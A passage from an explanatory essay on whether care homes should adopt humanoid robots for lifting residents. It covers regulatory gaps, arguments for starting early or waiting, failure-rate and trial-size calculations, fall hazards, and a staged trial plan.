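The revised ISO 13482 is closer to what a care home needs, because it deals with physical contact. However, the German text of ISO's *Robotics* (2024), an earlier draft of the revision, states that it contains no requirements for transporting people with service robots. The final text may differ, but if it keeps this exclusion, a manufacturer and its safety assessor would have to decide whether carrying a resident two metres from bed to wheelchair counts as transport. A manager shouldn't take a certificate for a robot that carries trays as evidence that the same robot can carry a person.

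The standard also excludes medical uses. In the EU, whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it to do, and compensating for a disability counts as a medical purpose. A humanoid sold for fetching towels would probably not be a medical device, but it could become one, without any visible change, if the manufacturer later adds software for lifting disabled residents. A home that rents a general-purpose robot should therefore check which tasks the manufacturer has approved, and check again after every update.

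European machinery law will cover many robots that are not medical devices. The Serbian standards institute lists the draft revision of ISO 13482 as related to both the old Machinery Directive and the new regulation, but does not mark it as a harmonised standard. Manufacturers can use compliance with a harmonised standard as formal evidence that they meet the law. They can still follow the draft, but they would also have to demonstrate safety in other ways.

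An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from August 2028. A home that starts using a lifting humanoid in 2027 would do so before then, though the rest of product safety law would still protect residents.

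Research on humanoid safety has similar gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021 and found that most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or ethics. It also found that standards lagged behind the technology. The federation that produced the sales figures also lists safety standards among the things holding humanoids back, along with training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case.

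### The case for starting in care homes

Miller and colleagues, who built the AIREC lifting system, argue that physical care is a more urgent use for robots than the household chores that get most of the field's attention, even if chores such as folding laundry are easier. They expect nearly a quarter of the world's population to be 65 or older by 2100. People who need help to move can do so only when someone else is available, so a shortage of carers limits their independence as well as their care.

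Care workers are in short supply, though the size of the shortage varies by country and year. Officials in China estimate that 35 million older people there need long-term care because of disabilities. Cui and colleagues cite a study, conducted after the start of the pandemic, in which 58% of US nursing homes were limiting admissions for lack of staff. A 2024 follow-up found that employment in skilled nursing facilities was only 0.1% below its projected level. The worst of the American shortage may have passed, although a home can match a projection and still have too few people on a night shift.

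Staff would benefit too. Transfers caused about half of the serious back injuries in the Japanese accident reports described earlier, and most of the injured workers were alone. Even an expensive robot could be worth its price if it did the heaviest lifts and let experienced workers stay in the job longer.

A care home also has advantages over a private house for trying an unfinished robot. Staff already know how to move people, and a hoist is often available if the robot stops. The rooms are similar, so engineers could adapt a robot to one bed and bathroom layout and reuse that work in many rooms. Wang Youhua, a gerontology professor quoted by Xinhua, expects nursing homes to remain the main market for the next two or three years, because the robots still struggle with dialect, noise and emergencies and cost more than human carers.

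Residents notice faults that engineers miss. The company that supplies exoskeletons to the Beijing centre learned only from an 80-year-old visitor that he had more trouble with stairs than with level ground, and it hurried to develop a stair-climbing mode. Of the 43 robots deployed there, about ten have gone back for changes based on users' comments. Users also revealed the dialect problem in Qingdao. Developers who exclude frail people from every trial will probably design robots that don't meet those people's needs.

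Some companies also see care as a route into a bigger market. Devanthro, which makes a humanoid called Robody, says in *From Care To every home* that it is starting with elder care because the need is greatest there. It adds that every gesture the robot learns in care will help build the home humanoid that everyone needs. That may well be good business, but it gives a manager reason to ask whether a trial is meant to benefit residents or future customers.

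### The case for waiting, and the replies

The argument that care homes should go first because they have trained staff on site is hard to reconcile with the argument that they need robots because they are short of staff. A robot that still needs close supervision doesn't free the worker who supervises it. A home with enough staff to watch every humanoid lift could have them operate a hoist instead, and a trial would be unsafe in a home without enough staff. Supporters can reply that close supervision is temporary, like training a new employee, and that homes would recover the time later. This is reasonable if someone else pays for the extra staff during the trial. If the home has to take them from its existing rota, other residents will wait longer for care.

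The hoist is the obvious alternative, since it can already lift people far heavier than AIREC's 15 kg mannequin. But nearly one in five Japanese owners had stopped using their transfer devices, and those still using such equipment often complained about the time needed to fetch and fit it. A humanoid that came to the bedside by itself and needed no sling would remove much of this inconvenience. It would have to be quick, though, and AIREC's lift ran at a third of its planned speed. For much less money, a home could try buying a second hoist or keeping the first one nearer the bedrooms.

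The first version of any machine is more dangerous to frail people, even with workers nearby. Lifting by hand also injures residents, and nobody knows how often. Supporters of adopting humanoids early might point this out, but it is a reason to start measuring injuries from manual lifts and hoists, which care homes can do now without robots.

Consent is an even harder problem in care homes. Someone who buys a NEO has chosen to live with it and can return it. A resident with dementia may not be able to decide whether to join a trial, and she can't easily leave because she depends on the home for her bed and meals.

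Miller and colleagues support their case by quoting Henry Evans, an American who lost his speech and the use of his limbs after a stroke in 2002. He wrote that for severely disabled people, "robots are the best hope for significant independence". His testimony strongly supports developing these machines, but it doesn't show that care homes should adopt them first, because he helped to pioneer assistive robots and can decide what risks to take. Disabled adults who want a lifting robot, understand the danger and can stop the machine may be better first users than residents with dementia. They would also gain the most from not having to wait for a carer. Those with no feeling in their legs would still need skin and bone checks because, as the exoskeleton fractures showed, they might not notice an injury.

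Miller and colleagues, comparing care with household automation, cite a 2026 *Science* article by the roboticist Aude Billard, *Should humanoid robots in every household really be a top priority?* Doubts about putting humanoids in every household would not settle whether care homes should have them sooner. Her earlier editorial in the same journal is more relevant to lifting. Billard (2025) argued that robots working around people need an accurate sense of touch and of where their own bodies are. Buying a robot like AIREC for lifting before it has whole-body touch sensing would skip a requirement that Miller and colleagues also consider essential.

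Waiting also has drawbacks, which could be serious if robots turn out to be safe. Staff would go on hurting their backs, and some residents would spend longer in bed than they wanted. But the wait may be shorter than many people expect. The roboticist Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, such as washing windows and spreading peanut butter, and expected them to take years. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American.

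Both sides can use that result. If robots improve this fast, a home that buys one in 2026 could own an outdated machine by 2028, and a later model may be both cheaper and safer. But practice with household objects won't teach a robot how hard it may press on an 85-year-old's ribs. Somebody will eventually have to study contact with frail people, and waiting alone won't make that happen. The important questions are which machine they study first and how much is known about it by then.

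### What a 4% failure rate would mean

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is impressive for a factory job with real parts. A home with 25 residents who each need eight transfers a day carries out 200, and if a robot failed at the same rate, it would fail in

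200 × 0.04 = 8 lifts a day

or about 2,900 a year. A resident who was lifted eight times would have a 28% chance of at least one failed lift that day, since 1 − 0.96⁸ = 0.28.

Packing parts and lifting people are different tasks, so the 4% rate from packing doesn't predict how well a robot would lift residents. A lifting robot might do better, because it would repeat a smaller set of movements, or worse, because residents move and parts don't. Dropping a resident could also cause an injury, whereas a robot that drops a part can pick up another. At Figure's 56%, the home would have 88 failures a day, but that result comes from long household tasks in unfamiliar homes, which are even less like a bedside lift.

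Most failures need not hurt anyone. The robot might fail to find the resident's shoulder and stop before touching her, which would cost a few minutes. The danger comes from failures that happen while she is in the air. If the aim is no more than one serious injury in 100,000 lifts, a robot that fails in 4% of them may let only one failure in 4,000 end in a serious injury:

0.00001 ÷ 0.04 = 1 ÷ 4,000

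The safe stop would therefore matter more than the success rate. Raising success from 96% to 99% would cut failures by three quarters, but the robot could become more dangerous overall if the remaining failures happened later in the lift. Developers of lifting robots who report a success rate should also report how each failure ended and whether the person was supported at the time.

Even harmless failures take up staff time. If a worker needs ten minutes to finish each failed transfer using a hoist, eight failures a day would take 80 minutes. The failures would also be unpredictable, so the home would have to keep someone free.

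### How many lifts it would take to show safety

The earlier rule for a trial without injuries, three divided by the number of uses, comes from a short calculation. If each lift has a chance p of causing a serious injury, the chance of getting through n lifts without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with an injury-free trial is the one that would give this result only 5% of the time:

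(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when p is small

At 200 lifts a day, one home would need 1,500 days to complete the 300,000 injury-free lifts that show a rate below one in 100,000. If injuries happen, the trial has to be longer to support the same claim:

| Serious injuries during the trial | Lifts needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | Time in one home | Time in 50 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
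| 0 | 300,000 | 4.1 years | 30 days |
| 1 | 474,000 | 6.5 years | 47 days |
| 2 | 630,000 | 8.6 years | 63 days |
| 3 | 775,000 | 10.6 years | 78 days |

These numbers hold only if staff notice every serious injury. If they miss half, the home needs twice as many lifts. The calculation also relies on every lift being an independent event with the same risk, which is false. Two hundred lifts a day in one home involve only about 25 people, and a robot that hurts people with a particular stiff joint will hurt the same resident repeatedly, or no one if nobody in the home has the condition. A trial in fifty homes would include about 1,250 people, but more likely than not, none of them would have a condition that affects one resident in 2,000.

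The robot's software and the way staff supervise it must also stay the same throughout, which is easier over 30 days than over four years. This is another advantage of sharing the work among homes. But a month is too short to see what happens when workers grow used to the machine and stop watching it closely. The best trial would run in many homes and continue in a few of them for a year or more.

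A target of one serious injury per 100,000 lifts is not especially demanding. A home that does 200 lifts a day does 73,000 a year, so at that rate it would have a serious injury about every 16 months, and fifty such homes would have about 36 a year. Nobody knows whether this is higher or lower than the rate with a hoist. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million lifts without a serious injury, or 300 days of lifts in 50 homes.

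Starting with an untested robot in all 50 homes at once would be reckless. If it seriously injured one person in every 1,000 lifts, about ten people would be hurt on the first day. To limit the harm, one home could start with 3,000 lifts over 15 days. If nobody were seriously hurt, a serious injury rate above one in 1,000 lifts would be unlikely. Five homes could then do 30,000 lifts in 30 days, which would lower that limit to one in 10,000 if there were again no serious injuries, before 50 homes attempt the full 300,000. At each step, a single serious injury should stop the trial until engineers understand the cause.

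### A staged route: errands, volunteers, then residents

A cautious programme would start with errands that involve no deliberate contact with residents. Bram Vanderborght, a roboticist interviewed by the Brussels university VUB, suggests that robots could deliver meals and medication in care homes. A home could learn whether staff still use the robot after the first month and whether residents are frightened of it. It could also practise recording near misses while the consequences are mild.

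Even a humanoid that never means to touch anyone can fall on someone. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) points out that this is a particular danger for people with limited mobility, who can't get out of the way. The speed of the fall is easy to estimate by treating the robot as a stiff, even pole that topples from its feet. The top of the pole moves at

v = √(3 × g × (H − h))

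where H is the robot's height, h the height of whatever it hits and g is 9.81 m/s². A robot 1.7 m tall that hits the head of someone in a chair, 1.2 m above the floor, would be moving at about 3.8 metres per second. In the earlier example, the limit for a light robot arm hitting a forearm was 1.3 metres per second. A real humanoid has joints that fold, so it might fall more slowly, but it could also stumble forwards and hit harder.

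Pressing an emergency stop could make a two-legged robot fall. Dennis Hong, who builds humanoids, told ElDiwiny in *An Interview with Dennis Hong* that most emergency stops cut the power, and that a humanoid should instead enter a damped mode and sink slowly. Homes should ask to see this demonstrated before letting a two-legged robot into a room with residents. They could also keep the robot at least its own height away from anyone sitting down, though this is hard in a narrow corridor or shared bedroom.

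A robot with a wide wheeled base, such as the New Hampshire reminder robot, avoids most of the problem. Users have compared that robot to a coat rack. Momotaz Begum, who leads the project, found that people had wanted something more like a pet but that looks turned out not to matter. Deliveries don't require a humanoid either. Companies sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, and the Beijing centre already uses a delivery robot to take trays to diners. A home that only wants errands done has little reason to buy a humanoid. Even if the home wants to prepare for lifting residents, a robot's good record with trays is almost no evidence of how it would handle a person's body.

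The second stage would be tests with healthy volunteers, who can consent, describe what hurts and press a stop button. Before that, the robot should lift full-weight mannequins with live sensor control, which AIREC has not yet done. During the lifts, volunteers could deliberately go limp, stiffen or grab the bed rail. Lifting 30 people 100 times each would provide 3,000 lifts, and if nobody was dropped, a drop rate above one in 1,000 would be unlikely. Tests on healthy people can't show how fragile skin or thin bone responds, but researchers could use pressure-sensing pads to compare the robot's grip with a sling on the same volunteer, and stop if the robot pressed harder or dragged the skin more.

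Supervised lifts with residents would come last, in homes that already record injuries from hoists and manual transfers. The first participants should be residents who can consent and who ask to take part. Two workers should attend every lift, one at the stop control and one with a hand on the resident, and a hoist should be kept beside the bed. Residents with dementia should join only later, under the research rules described above.

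Supervision would make the robot look safer than it is. If the workers prevent nine out of ten injuries, an injury rate of one in 100,000 during the trial could rise to one in 10,000 once they leave. The trial therefore has to count every time a worker steadies the resident or stops the machine, and independent reviewers should judge what would probably have happened without the help. A manufacturer that wants to sell the robot as a replacement for the second worker would need to show that these interventions had become extremely rare, then run a further trial with one worker present.

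The staged route has weaknesses too. It is slow, and a company could run out of money before its robots reach residents. Each stage also tests a different risk, so passing one doesn't make the next safe. A home under pressure to show results might be tempted to move from carrying trays to lifting residents because the robot has become familiar. To prevent this, the home could agree the conditions for each stage in writing before the robot arrives, and let someone who is not responsible for the home's budget decide when to move on.
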